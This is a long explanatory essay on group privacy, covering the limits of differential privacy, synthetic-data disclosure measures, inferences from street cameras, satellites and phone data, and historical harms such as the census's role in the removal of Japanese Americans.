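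An error of more than ten people would occur about once in 22,000 publications. If the 10,000 people were a random sample from a larger city, sampling error would typically move the rate by 0.42 percentage points, 30 times as much as the noise does. The noise therefore makes almost no difference to an office deciding whether to send inspectors to this district.

The noise hides a small category better. In a building with 20 adults, it would shift the rate by about 7 points. The noise also grows with the number of questions, because answers about the same people share one privacy budget. If the agency splits a budget of 1 equally over 100 counts of the whole district, the noise in each count is typically about 141 people, or 1.4 points. A detailed map of where vendors stand at each hour could therefore become quite unreliable. The agency also has to decide what counts as one record. If a record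 is a single sighting, the guarantee covers one sighting, not all of a vendor's sightings.

Agencies and companies often choose much weaker guarantees. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports privacy budgets from 0.1 to more than 18. At 18, the factor *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> is more than 65 million, and the noise in the district's count is less than a tenth of a person.

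"Group privacy" has a third meaning in this literature, besides confidentiality within a group and protection against inference. It means that an *ε*-differentially private procedure also gives some protection to any *k* people together. Removing one person's record multiplies the probability of a result by at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, so removing all *k* records multiplies it by at most *e*<sup>*kε*</sup>. The guarantee therefore weakens from *ε* for one person to *kε* for the group.

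This can still be useful for a family. To give a family of four a joint guarantee of 1, the agency can set *ε* to one quarter. The noise is then about 5.7 people, which hardly affects the rate for the district. But for the 2,300 adults who work without a permit, *ε* = 1 gives practically no protection as a group, because it allows a result to be *e*<sup>2300</sup> times as likely with their records as without them, a number with 999 digits. A joint guarantee of 1 for all of them would require noise of about 3,250 people, which is larger than the count.

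### The census and the voters of North Carolina

This limit led to a public dispute in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues tested how well they could predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. They combined the ethnic make-up of each census block with statistics on how common each surname is in different ethnic groups. For the three main racial and ethnic groups, predictions based on the differentially private data seemed as accurate as those based on the 2010 census data. They concluded that the new system might not protect privacy in every respect.

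Ten specialists, including Dwork and Roth, replied to Kenny and colleagues in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They accepted the measurement but rejected the conclusion. They argued that the result showed the system had worked, because it had kept a useful statistical pattern while protecting each respondent's answers. Treating the prediction as a breach, they wrote, would mean defining "science to be a privacy attack".

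They also argued that the prediction is not really about the individual, because it may change if a voter moves across the country or changes her name, even though she is the same person. This is true, but it is also what worried Vedder about group profiles. The reply shows that the prediction does not expose anyone's census form, but it does not help a voter who wanted to keep her race from a political campaign that knows her name and address.

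A group inference can also come very close to revealing an individual's record. Suppose that 9,500 of the 10,000 members of a category have an illness. A differentially private count would report 95 per cent almost exactly, and anyone who knows that a particular woman belongs to the category can then be about 95 per cent sure that she is ill. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call this "non-independent reasoning", because it draws on other people's records on the assumption that hers comes from the same distribution. They note that differential privacy does not count such reasoning as a violation, and they investigate how much private information it can disclose. Defenders would answer that the woman's own record makes no difference here, but that would surprise someone who took "private" to mean that others would not find out about her illness.

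### Hiding a fact about the whole dataset

Some computer scientists have tried to protect the group-level fact itself. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala developed *Pufferfish*, a framework in which the data holder chooses what to hide by listing pairs of statements that outsiders should not be able to tell apart, such as "20 per cent of the residents belong to this faith" and "40 per cent of them do". The data holder also lists the probability distributions that might plausibly have produced the data. Under each distribution, the probability of any published result must be within a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> of the same value whichever statement in a pair is true. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the statements concern one person's record and the records are independent of each other.

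Wanrong Zhang, Olga Ohrimenko and Rachel Cummings used this framework to define *attribute privacy*, which protects a summary of a sensitive attribute in the dataset, such as its average, or a parameter of the distribution the data come from. This is much closer to the protection that residents of a settlement or members of a congregation might want.

Hiding a fact about a group can take far more noise than hiding one person's data. Suppose a city wants to publish the average monthly income of 10,000 residents, counting any income above 10,000 euros as 10,000. One resident can change the average by at most 1 euro, so differential privacy at *ε* = 1 needs noise of about 1.4 euros. Now suppose the city also wants to hide whether 20 or 40 per cent of the residents belong to a minority faith, whose members earn 1,000 euros less than others on average. If the two cases are otherwise alike, the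 city's average income differs by 200 euros between them, so hiding the difference takes 200 times as much noise, or about 280 euros.

Collecting more data increases the contrast. With a million residents, one person can change the average by only a cent, so protecting individuals takes less noise. Protecting the congregation takes as much noise as before, because the gap between the two cases is still 200 euros. If income were unrelated to faith, the city could publish the average without any extra noise. The city cannot give a useful answer about the share of believers, because that share is the secret it is trying to protect.

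The data holder must also know in advance what she wants to hide, and her list of distributions must include one that is close to the truth. This is a serious limitation for group inferences, because analysts choose the categories. When the insurer in Vedder's example linked people's car type to their health prospects, the link was new, so no holder of vehicle records would have thought to list it as a secret. Differential privacy does not require this foresight, but only because it does not try to hide patterns.

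### Whom a disclosure measure should count

The same choice arises for *synthetic data*, which are artificial records generated by a model trained on real ones. A hospital might release them so that researchers can study realistic but fictional patients. If the model has copied its training data too closely, the artificial records can reveal private information about real people, and someone has to measure how likely that is.

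Pilgram and colleagues put this question to 13 experts in three rounds of anonymous scoring. One of the statements they scored was that "attribute disclosure", the inference of a sensitive fact about someone, meaningfully applies only to people who are in the dataset. Under the same statement, penalising accurate predictions about anyone else, described there as group privacy, would require a "broader ethical framework". In the last round, ten experts strongly agreed, one agreed, one was neutral and one disagreed.

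The panel's reasoning resembles Dwork and Roth's. If a model predicts a disease well in people it has never seen, it has learned something general about the disease. A measure that penalised this would give its worst scores to the most useful medical data. The panel therefore recommended comparing predictions for people in the dataset with predictions for similar people outside it, and counting only the difference as disclosure. All 13 experts endorsed such a comparison.

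This is a sensible way to separate a leak from a discovery for the individual patient, but it does not count inferences that apply equally across a category. If the synthetic data can be used to predict a stigmatised illness with 90 per cent accuracy, both for patients in the dataset and for people outside it, the measured disclosure is zero. If the accuracy rises to 95 per cent for patients in the dataset and stays at 90 per cent for everyone else, only the extra 5 percentage points count.

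The agreement of 11 of the 13 experts is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The organisers wanted a technical assessment, and recruited mostly from the editorial board of one data privacy journal and the committee of one conference. They included no patients' representatives or members of ethics committees. They also defined privacy from the start as whether personal information is disclosed, leaving aside the harm that might follow. A panel of experts on discrimination might have voted differently.

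Pilgram and colleagues found no counterarguments in the panel's comments on the statement, but they mention some from outside the panel. Gal and Lynskey argue in a legal analysis that inferring facts about people outside a dataset could count as a privacy violation, although a law against it would probably meet free-speech objections in the United States. Mühlhoff and Mantelero each argue for extending privacy to groups or collectives. All four can accept that the panel's measure is right for what it measures, and still reply that a release may pass the test yet allow an insurer to pick out people who never gave the hospital any data. The panel's report accepts that a release can harm such people and that its measures cannot detect that harm.

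## What cameras, satellites and other sensors reveal about groups

Street photographs show more plainly than hospital records how inferences about a group can survive the protection of individuals. After a face is blurred, anyone can still see that the person is standing behind a food cart, riding with a delivery box or waiting outside a synagogue. Other sensors record even less about the person and more about their surroundings. A satellite records roofs and tents, for example, and a phone network records roughly where a handset was. How much an analyst can learn about a category, and how reliably, varies considerably between sensors.

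### Five months of New York streets

The most direct test of street photographs is the New York study by Franchi and colleagues. They borrowed the penetration test from computer security, where researchers attack a system to see how hard it is to break. Posing as a city authority, they attacked 25,232,608 images taken by Nexar dashcams between August 2023 and January 2024.

They call such a collection *dense street imagery*, meaning street photographs, mostly from vehicles, taken often enough to show short-lived events and movements. The dashcams supplied an average of 3,444 new images every 15 minutes across about 350 square miles, whereas Google Street View may not return to a street for years. Other collections are far larger. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, reportedly holds more than 3 trillion images, over ten times the 220 billion that Google reported for Street View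 in 2022.

The first experiment was the search for food trucks. The vision-language model took 2.3 days to pick out candidate images and the later steps took another 3.5 days, so the whole attack took less than six days. The resulting detector gives each find a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score that counts. The 196,183 flagged images came from a low threshold of 0.205. For a map of Jackson Heights, a part of Queens known for unlicensed vending, the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7. On their test images, 90 per cent of the detector's finds at that threshold were correct (its precision), and it found 50 per cent of the trucks (its recall).

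In the city as a whole, it probably finds fewer than half of the trucks. The test images came from a set that the vision-language model had already sorted, and that model had missed many trucks. It flagged 2,903 of about 560,000 images, and human checks suggested that 70 per cent of these, or about 2,000, showed a truck. (The researchers report checking 2,000 images, but the counts behind this percentage, 1,496 right and 645 wrong, add up to 2,141.) They also checked 200 of the unflagged images and found trucks in 3. The same rate across all the unflagged images would give about 8,400 with trucks, so the model may have found only one truck image in five. Because this estimate rests on just three images, the true share could lie anywhere between about 8 and 54 per cent. As with the two streets in the earlier example, though, missed trucks may hardly affect a ranking of corners.

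Franchi and colleagues then compared their detections with the city's records of food truck violations from the same months. The median distance from a violation to the nearest high-confidence detection was 127 feet (39 metres), and the smallest was 36 feet. This sounds precise, but they did not compare it with a chance baseline, and short distances are easy to get by chance when there are many detections. If *N* detections are scattered at random over an area *A*, the median distance from a given point to the nearest one is

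√(*A* · ln 2 / (π*N*)).

New York has about 300 square miles of land. If 100,000 images, about half of those flagged at the low threshold, also passed the stricter one, random scatter would give a median distance of 136 feet, only slightly more than the 127 feet in the study.

Real detections lie along streets, as the violations do, so the distance expected by chance is shorter than if they were scattered at random. They also cluster where cars photographed the same truck repeatedly, which makes that distance longer. Measuring the distance from each violation to an equal number of randomly chosen street photographs would have settled whether the detections are closer to violations than chance predicts. Without that comparison, the better evidence is the map of Jackson Heights, where detections and violations visibly overlap, although overlap is more likely in a well-known vending area.

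The second experiment was cruder because the team did not train a detector. They directly mapped the vision-language model's answers about cyclists with boxes on their backs for the lunch rush between 10 am and 2 pm. They checked 500 flagged images by hand and found that about 70 per cent were correct, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. They gave no estimate of how many delivery workers the model had missed. Most of the hotspots were in Manhattan and parts of Brooklyn. Unless the map adjusts for how many photographs the cars took in each area, some of this pattern will reflect where the cars drove.

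The researchers also had the model look for nurses, dog owners, protesters, police officers and people who appeared religious. They show example pictures for these groups but no error rates, so the measured results cover only two kinds of work, both of which involve bulky, distinctive equipment. The model may not recognise a nurse or a worshipper equally well. But it dates from 2024, and a city could now use a stronger one.

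An analyst can sometimes study a group without using a detector. If she knows when and where a protest took place, she can retrieve the images from that street and hour and look at who came. She can also study the vendors on a block known for street vending, then search for the same features elsewhere.

### What blurring leaves visible

Franchi and colleagues sort the groups that an analyst can find in street images into four types, according to what holds each group together.

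| Type of group | Examples | Cues that can remain when faces are blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organised | Protesters, a congregation | Dress, accessories, the place where people gather |
| Role-based | Nurses, police officers, construction workers | Uniforms, high-visibility vests, equipment |
| Cluster | People in a queue or at a crossing | Standing close together |
| Attribute-based | Children, ethnic groups, people with disabilities | Posture, a wheelchair, a white cane |

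Only the self-organised groups are clearly aware of themselves as groups. People at a crossing form a category only until the lights change. A shared attribute such as age lasts much longer, but the people who share it may never act together. The typology does not rank the groups by how easy they are to detect. A congregation may be easy to recognise on the steps of its church but not a street away, unless its members dress distinctively.

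Some cues come from a person's surroundings rather than their appearance. Someone waiting for a bus near people with placards may be counted as a protester, which researchers have called the "lookalike" effect. A food truck reveals its vendor's trade even if the vendor is out of sight inside and the truck's number plate is blurred.

Nexar now blurs whole bodies, which removes more of these cues, but colours often remain visible. In one of the images, a traffic officer is a blurred rectangle, but the neon green above black and the location at the corner of a junction still show the officer's job. In another, all the shoppers are blurred, but the scene is still recognisably a farmers' market. Franchi and colleagues add that if a system blurs many similar objects in a similar way, software can cluster the results. For example, it could group blurred construction workers in green vests even if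 no faces are visible.

Whole-body blurring also makes the pictures less useful, especially on crowded pavements. Of the 200 checked images that the vision-language model had not flagged, three did show a truck, and in two of those a blurred pedestrian partly or almost fully covered it. That may help the vendor, but researchers studying pavements or traffic lose information in the same way. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 5.3 per cent drop in how precisely a program could outline separate objects in street scenes after ordinary blurring.

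Their own system replaces pedestrians instead of blurring them. It detects each person, describes their pose and build, and has an image generator paint in someone else with randomly chosen clothing colours. To test it, they had a program search for the same person in other pictures. Its first guess was right 62.4 per cent of the time with the original images and 16.9 per cent with the altered ones. The gain is large for individuals but much smaller for groups, because the system deliberately keeps each person's pose, build and actions. It also keeps uniformed staff in uniform so that the scene stays realistic, which means a police officer would be replaced by a different police officer.

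The system then looks for other revealing objects and judges them partly by whether they are on private or public property. This helps if an object points to one household. It is less clear what such a system should do about a food cart, which is in a public place and is the reason an inspector would want the picture.

Removing the coordinates from an image may not hide where it was taken. Aufschläger and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 named the right metropolitan area for 99 per cent of the photographs in one benchmark. With web search and zoom tools, its median error on a set of high-risk pictures was 1.09 kilometres, which is accurate enough to place a crowd in a city but not at a street corner. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (Li and Knoblauch, 2026) shows the kind of reasoning involved. Given a street photograph from Florida, Google's Gemini 3.5 pointed to the mix of palms and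 pines, the single-storey stucco house and the flat ground, none of which is about a person.

### Tents, traffic and headscarves

Other researchers have used street images to study groups for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. In *A New Lens on Homelessness*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted better data on where homeless people in San Francisco pitch their tents, so that the city could direct outreach, sanitation and health care. Official counts cover only a few days each quarter. The team collected about 1.9 million street photographs that volunteers had uploaded between 2016 and 2024, and ran a ready-made detector that had never been trained on such tents. People had to review only about 2,000 images, mostly to remove false matches such as market tents and vehicles under tarpaulins.

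They then added calls to the city's 311 service line in which residents had reported tents. The combined data had 228,183 sightings of tents and 43,809 checks that found none. Nearly all the sightings seem to have come from the calls, since the detector had flagged so few photographs. The photographs mainly helped to show where there were no tents, which complaints cannot do. A statistical model used these data to estimate the number of tents in each of 4,379 squares, a tenth of a mile wide, every day for more than eight years.

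The model's estimates followed the official counts through the rise and fall of 2020 and 2021, but from 2022 they spiked while the city counted only a modest increase. They also suggested that tents had spread from downtown and the Mission District to other areas, including the Sunset District. Even with errors, such a map could be very useful to outreach teams. It would be just as useful to a department that wanted to clear the tents, and the people living in them would have no say in which department received it.

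Low-resolution images can be enough to count the members of a category. *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems* (2025) describes a study of New York's congestion charge that used 9,120,384 snapshots from 936 public traffic cameras. The images are only 240 pixels high, far too coarse to identify most faces. Software could still count cars, trucks, pedestrians and bicycles, which let the researchers compare the first months of 2025, when the charge was in force, with the same months of 2024. Low resolution therefore protects a cyclist's identity much better than it hides the fact that cyclists use a street, although a count of bicycles is fairly harmless in itself.

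Researchers have also used video to infer religion, a more sensitive feature. Caliskan and colleagues took more than 1,400 YouTube videos of Turkish streets, sorted the pedestrians into religious and non-religious people, and estimated how far apart the two groups walked. Ke (2025), in *A Computer Vision–Based Proxy for Political Polarization in Religious Countries*, linked these distances to election results in Turkey's 81 provinces. Ke found that votes were more widely dispersed where the two groups kept further apart, and read this as a sign of political polarisation.

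The political conclusion is doubtful. Ke measures dispersion by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the vote that party *i* receives. With natural logarithms, a province split evenly between two hostile parties scores 0.69, and a province split evenly among six parties scores 1.79. The second province has more varied voters, but most people would call the first one more polarised. Ke also weights the parties by their ideology, which may help, though the measure still starts from how widely the votes are spread.

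Whether or not that conclusion holds, a program classified these pedestrians by religion years after somebody filmed them in the street, and they were used as evidence about the politics of their province. Ke recommends trying the method in Iran and Israel, where dress also marks religious groups. Iran enforces religious dress codes, and a program that sorts women by what they wear could help the state pick out those who break them.

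### What the picture adds to existing records

Some facts about a group, such as its poverty rate, are not visible in any single photograph, but streets in poor areas tend to look different from those elsewhere. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate poverty from 19,480 Street View images of 1,145 small census areas, about 17 per area. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o assess each image and averaged the results by area. The resulting pattern broadly matched official poverty statistics.

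Such estimates can be made from images with no people in them. *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery* (2026) attempts something similar for segregation. One of its simpler methods reduces each street photograph to the share of pixels showing each of 150 kinds of thing. It then averages the shares of the most frequent kinds over a neighbourhood and looks for a statistical relationship with the measure of segregation. Blurring every pedestrian would change this calculation very little.

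It is harder to tell whether the images improve the predictions. A model may estimate high house prices from a picture of a Manhattan street because it recognises Manhattan. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) examined 33 recent studies that predict features of buildings from street images. None had checked how accurate predictions would be using only the location or the records of neighbouring buildings.

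Tan made this comparison for seven features of streets, buildings and neighbourhoods, using three small, cheap vision-language models. Statistics from neighbouring areas predicted population and house prices at least as well as the images did. In the population test, each area had a score from 0 to 9.9 according to its rank. Models given only images were off by 2.03 to 2.65 points on average, while taking the median of the five nearest areas gave a smaller error. The models could also miss features that were visible in the images. They detected at most 24 per cent of road damage, and one detected less than 5 per cent. Larger models might well do better.

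The photographs were more useful for identifying a building's type and function, and for counting the floors of low buildings. Their advantage in counting floors was larger where records were sparse, growing by 5.7 percentage points each time the distance to the nearest building with a recorded number of floors doubled.

Blurring or withholding street images will therefore not do much to hide a neighbourhood's income if public statistics already include its income or that of the areas around it. But a camera can add a great deal about groups that official records miss, such as where unlicensed vendors stand at noon or where someone put up a tent last night. The same reasoning applies to the 127 feet in New York. A detection close to a recorded violation suggests that the detector works, but the city already knew about that corner. Detections far from any recorded violation would give the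 city new information, but the violation records cannot confirm that they are correct.

### Roofs seen from orbit

Satellite images show how people live, though they rarely show anything recognisable about an individual. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers a square of ground 15 centimetres wide, so a person seen from above takes up only a handful of pixels. Analysts use roofing materials, the width and condition of roads, the density of buildings and the amount of green space as signs of wealth or poverty. Aid organisations combine these signs with surveys to estimate who would suffer most in a flood or an earthquake.

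Visible signs of wealth and poverty vary by region. A metal roof may indicate poverty in one region and relative comfort in another, so analysts need household surveys to interpret it in a particular place.

A model can also miss a group. Li and Knoblauch expect that software trained on buildings in American or European cities will miss informal settlements in sub-Saharan Africa, where houses stand close together and vary more in construction. Their position paper does not measure this, but the prediction is plausible, since open maps also cover richer countries much better. Being missed may protect residents from an authority that wants to evict them, but it will not help them if rescuers use the same map after a flood.

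Tents are harder to detect from above than from the street. *Survey of City-Wide Homelessness Detection Through Environmental Sensing* (2025) reports a success rate of 73.68 per cent for TentNet, an earlier system that searches satellite images for homeless people's tents. Sharp images are expensive, and a tree or a bridge can hide a tent. Counting tents also misses people who sleep in cars or doorways.

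Satellite images are getting cheaper. McAmis, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Over Fences and Into Yards*, ordered a new picture of their own campus from an American company for about $175 and received it within a couple of days, without speaking to anyone. It covered more than nine square miles at a resolution of 75 centimetres. Older companies asked for at least $5,000. Some satellites could photograph the same place up to 15 times a day, frequently enough to track the growth of a camp.

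McAmis and colleagues also surveyed 99 Americans about such satellite images. Only 32 per cent had known that commercial satellites existed. Most were comfortable with very sharp pictures of themselves, but 84 per cent did not want them taken more than once a day. Nearly everyone accepted images of a rainforest, but only 54 per cent accepted images of Native lands, 33 per cent of a religious centre and 28 per cent of a mental health clinic. More would give access to the police (71 per cent) than to employers (19 per cent). This fits the theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in that social setting.

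The respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they were more often male, white and Democratic than Americans in general. The survey was mainly about individual privacy. About 78 per cent of respondents accepted the use of satellites to spot buildings put up without a permit. They may have been thinking of a neighbour's extension, but the same use would also pick out informal settlements, which consist largely of such buildings.

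### Phones, running routes and demographic data

Phone records show how people move, which a single satellite image cannot. Network operators record a phone's approximate position when someone uses it, and apps can log its position far more precisely. Subramanian and Jain (2026) note in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, a review of mapping systems built on language models, that such logs reveal where people live and work even if they agreed to share their location only for navigation or fitness tracking. Brokers such as SafeGraph and Unacast can legally combine and sell location data.

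Franchi and colleagues cite a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Inferences about a group do not require singling anyone out. An analyst could select all the phones that were at a certain mosque on three Fridays in a row, find where they are at night, and publish a map that shows only the number of these phones in each district. If the numbers are large enough, no worshipper is identifiable on the map, but it still shows where the congregation lives.

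The same procedure can save lives. Disaster researchers use phone records, as they did in Haiti, to estimate how many people are in a danger zone and where those people go when they leave. Li and Knoblauch mention tracking displaced people by phone data as one of the uses that now need rules. They recommend protections such as merging individual routes before anyone shares the data. This would make it harder to follow one family, but the merged data would still show the camp that all the routes lead to.

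Strava, a fitness app whose users record their runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of their combined activity. In 2018 it became clear that the map had accidentally revealed the locations of military bases in conflict zones and how people moved around inside them. Subramanian and Jain point out that the combined records revealed the layout of a base, although no single runner's record was meant to.

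Combining data usually protects people by mixing each person with many others, but it can still expose the group. On Strava's map, a bright line in the middle of London could come from almost anyone, while one in a desert where hardly anybody except foreign soldiers used the app came from the soldiers. Adding more soldiers to the data would have made each of them harder to pick out, but it would also have made the outline of their base clearer.

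Nathaniel Raymond, a researcher on humanitarian work, has proposed the term *demographically identifiable information* to cover all these cases. It means any data, individual or combined, that allow someone to classify, identify or track people, named or unnamed, by a demographic feature such as ethnicity, religion, income, health, occupation or location. It can include personal data, census tables, satellite images and environmental measurements, if they allow such an inference. The category may be familiar, such as a faith, or one that the people who collected the data constructed.

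By this definition, Strava's map was demographically identifiable information about soldiers. A picture of a settlement's roofs also qualifies if an analyst can use it to tell poor households from richer ones. The term covers what someone could find out about a category of people, whereas the usual safeguards deal with whether a name or face appears. This makes it useful to aid agencies, which often work with people who would be in danger if an armed group learned where members of their ethnic group were sheltering.

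Raymond's definition is very broad because it includes data that become revealing only in combination with other data. A harmless map of wells may become demographically identifiable information when somebody else publishes a map of which communities use them, so an agency cannot tell from its own files alone whether its data qualify. The definition also doesn't determine which maps an agency should withhold, since a map that leads a rescue team to a flooded settlement has to show where the settlement is.

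## Harms that reach people through their category

Whether a group inference does harm depends on who acts on it, and sometimes only on who believes it. An inference may contain a claim about where the members of a category are, for example that many Roma families live on a certain street, and a claim about what they are like, for example that they tend to steal. An official can be right about where the families live and wrong that they tend to steal, and both claims may harm them.

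The harms reach people in four main ways, which often overlap. Some harms fall on individual members, as when a bank refuses someone a loan. Others damage something the group's members can only have together, such as a market, a religious service or a neighbourhood.

| How the harm arrives | Must the inference be true? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody targets a place or category | Roughly true about where people are, but not about what they are like | On members one by one, and on common life if the group is scattered |
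| Members pay more or get a refusal | No | On members one by one |
| A stigma attaches to the category | No, others need only believe it | On every member, and sometimes on shared beliefs |
| People stop gathering or working in public | No, members need only fear it | Mostly on common life |

### Counting people in order to remove them

In 1942 the US government forced more than 110,000 people of Japanese origin from the West Coast into ten camps, where they stayed for one to three years. The Census Bureau helped the army find them. The detainees lost jobs and assets (Arellano-Bover, 2019, *Displacement, Diversity, and Mobility*).

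*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes the help the Census Bureau gave with the removal of Japanese Americans. The 1940 census had recorded race, and the bureau published its first special figures on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it gave the military counts for census tracts, which are small areas within a city or county. In late February it posted a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to assist with the removal. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block.

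These tables and maps contained no names. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures *mesodata*, meaning totals for areas small enough that someone can use them to find a group in the field. A total for one village may be enough, but a total for a large city has to be broken down by tract or block.

The census law of 1929 barred outsiders from seeing individual returns, and a count for a block is not an individual return. But the census historians Anderson and Seltzer point out in *Discussion* that the law also said nobody should use the information to the detriment of the people it concerned. They report broad agreement that the bureau broke the spirit of its promise, if not the letter.

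In 2000 the Census Bureau acknowledged and apologised for sharing the aggregate data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007). Whether it had also handed over names was disputed for decades. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer produced documents showing that it had done so in 1943 for people in the Washington, D.C., area. The records do not show that it did the same elsewhere, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Even the release of names was legal by then, because Congress had lifted the confidentiality rule in March 1942, a change that the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had campaigned for.

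The census counts were accurate enough to be useful, but there was little evidence for the belief that made them dangerous, that people of Japanese ancestry were disloyal as a group. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover argued at the time that nobody had made the security case for a mass removal. A federal commission later found no military necessity and blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. A more accurate census would only have made Japanese Americans easier to find.

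The removal also broke up neighbourhoods. The Japantowns of West Coast cities had been cultural and economic centres. A family returning from a camp could look for a new home but could not restore a street of shops and neighbours by itself. UCLA CNK (2025), a research centre in Los Angeles, has used individual records from the 1940 and 1950 censuses to study how the Japantowns changed.

A similar dispute arose in 2004, when it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code and detailed ancestry. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation that Anderson and Seltzer found absurd. The transfer is documented, but its purpose remains in doubt, and Anderson and Seltzer do not claim that it harmed anyone.

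### Watching over civilians in Sudan

People who want to protect a group may need the same information as people who want to attack it. The Satellite Sentinel Project began in December 2010, about two weeks before southern Sudan voted on independence. Observers feared atrocities against particular ethnic groups in three border regions, and hardly anyone could get in to check. The project combined reports from the ground with high-resolution satellite images and published its findings on alleged attacks and apparent threats.

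Nathaniel Raymond, who directed the project's operations until the summer of 2012, describes it in the volume by Taylor and colleagues. The project worked out the location, number and movements of civilians and armed forces with almost no personal data. It could not ask the civilians for permission. Raymond calls this the "consent paradox", because organisations turn to remote sensing when they cannot reach people, and so cannot ask for their consent.

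Anyone could read the published reports, including the armed forces they described. Raymond and colleagues have acknowledged that reporting in near real time may have served those forces as intelligence. They have also asked what happens to civilians when such a map is wrong or right. A wrong map might send help to an empty valley, and a militia might use a correct one to find people who are hiding.

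Raymond helped create the risk he describes, which gives his account some weight. But he does not trace any particular attack to a published image, and he writes that the effects of such projects on the people concerned are mostly unknown and often impossible to measure.

He uses an invented case to show how the danger could arise. A UN agency publishes a map of refugee camps that shows which camp has had the most new arrivals but leaves out a centre for former child soldiers. Another agency writes in a blog post that it is helping such children at the camp with the most new arrivals, which it does not name. An armed group reads both, finds the camp and abducts the children. Both publications are true and neither identifies a child. Each agency has been careful, but neither has checked its publication against the other's.

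### Scoring every car in Roermond

In January 2019 the Dutch police began an experiment in Roermond, a city near the German border with a large shopping centre. Cameras and other sensors recorded every car in and around the city, and software gave each car a risk score meant to predict whether the people in it had come to shoplift or pick pockets. If the score was high, officers tried to stop the car and check the identity of everyone inside.

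Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) is the main source on this "Sensing Project". It draws on public documents, press reports and an interview with two senior officers. The project targeted what the police called "mobile banditry", property crime that they attributed mainly to people from eastern Europe. Some of the model's indicators were used to assess whether a car's occupants came from there. Others were very general, such as a German car with several passengers heading for the shopping centre.

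Amnesty concludes that the project discriminated by nationality and singled out Roma. The police disputed this. A spokeswoman told the Taipei Times (2021) that an eastern European number plate "by itself was never enough" to draw special attention, and that a person always checked the data. Her answer implies that the plate still counted, though not on its own. The police ended the project in October 2020 and said they lacked the staff to follow up its results.

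Nobody knows whether it prevented any theft. The police admitted to Amnesty that its design did not let them measure this properly, and they kept poor records of the stops. If their profile was wrong, they therefore had little chance of finding out.

Even a profile that is right on average puts a burden on innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary visits by honest drivers, but 5 per cent if the car has a Romanian plate. If the flags are independent of each other, an honest driver who visits ten times has a chance of

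1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10 per cent

of at least one wrong flag. For an honest Romanian driver the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. This gap would remain even if thieves really were more common in cars with Romanian plates. Each driver suffers the stop alone, but drivers who know why it keeps happening also learn what the police think of people like them.

### Higher prices for people like you

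Shops and insurers mostly sort customers to make money, not to hurt anyone. Li (2025), in *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing*, cites the office supplier Staples, which reportedly showed lower prices online to customers who seemed to be within about 20 miles of a competing shop and charged everyone else more. Li calls such pricing "affinity-based" when it relies on characteristics that customers share rather than on who they are.

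An inference about a category can harm a person whether or not it is true of them. A seller can correctly infer that a customer has no other shop nearby and take advantage of their lack of choice. An insurer can refuse a healthy applicant because they live in an unhealthy postcode.

The loss to each person may be too small to complain about. A surcharge of 2 euros on each of 50,000 customers brings in 100,000 euros, but any one customer is unlikely to go to court over 2 euros.

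Some people gain from personalised pricing. A seller that charges more to those who can pay more can offer discounts to people on low incomes who could not otherwise afford the product. Britain's Office of Fair Trading could not say whether personalised pricing was good or bad for consumers in general, because too much depended on the market. There is therefore a much stronger case against using it on particular categories of people, such as those who already have few shops to choose from, than against sorting customers at all.

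### A finding about a whole tribe

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in and around the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members, who understood it was for diabetes research. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. A member of the tribe discovered this in 2003 at a doctoral presentation, and lawsuits followed. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and to return the remaining blood.

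The parties settled before a trial, so it is still disputed whether the researchers went beyond their permission. Members said they had agreed only to research on diabetes. The geneticist who led the work said the consent was wider, and the form did refer to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders".

A finding about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects every member of the small tribe, including those who refused to take part and children born later. Any problem with consent concerns only the people who gave blood. Removing the donors' names would not have protected the rest of the tribe, because the finding is about the Havasupai as a group. It can also embarrass them whether or not it is correct.

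The migration research affected a belief that members share. Their tradition holds that the tribe originated in the canyon, while geneticists trace the ancestors of Native Americans to Asia. The geneticists may well be right, but members could still object that researchers had used members' blood, without asking, to contradict a belief central to much of the tribe's life.

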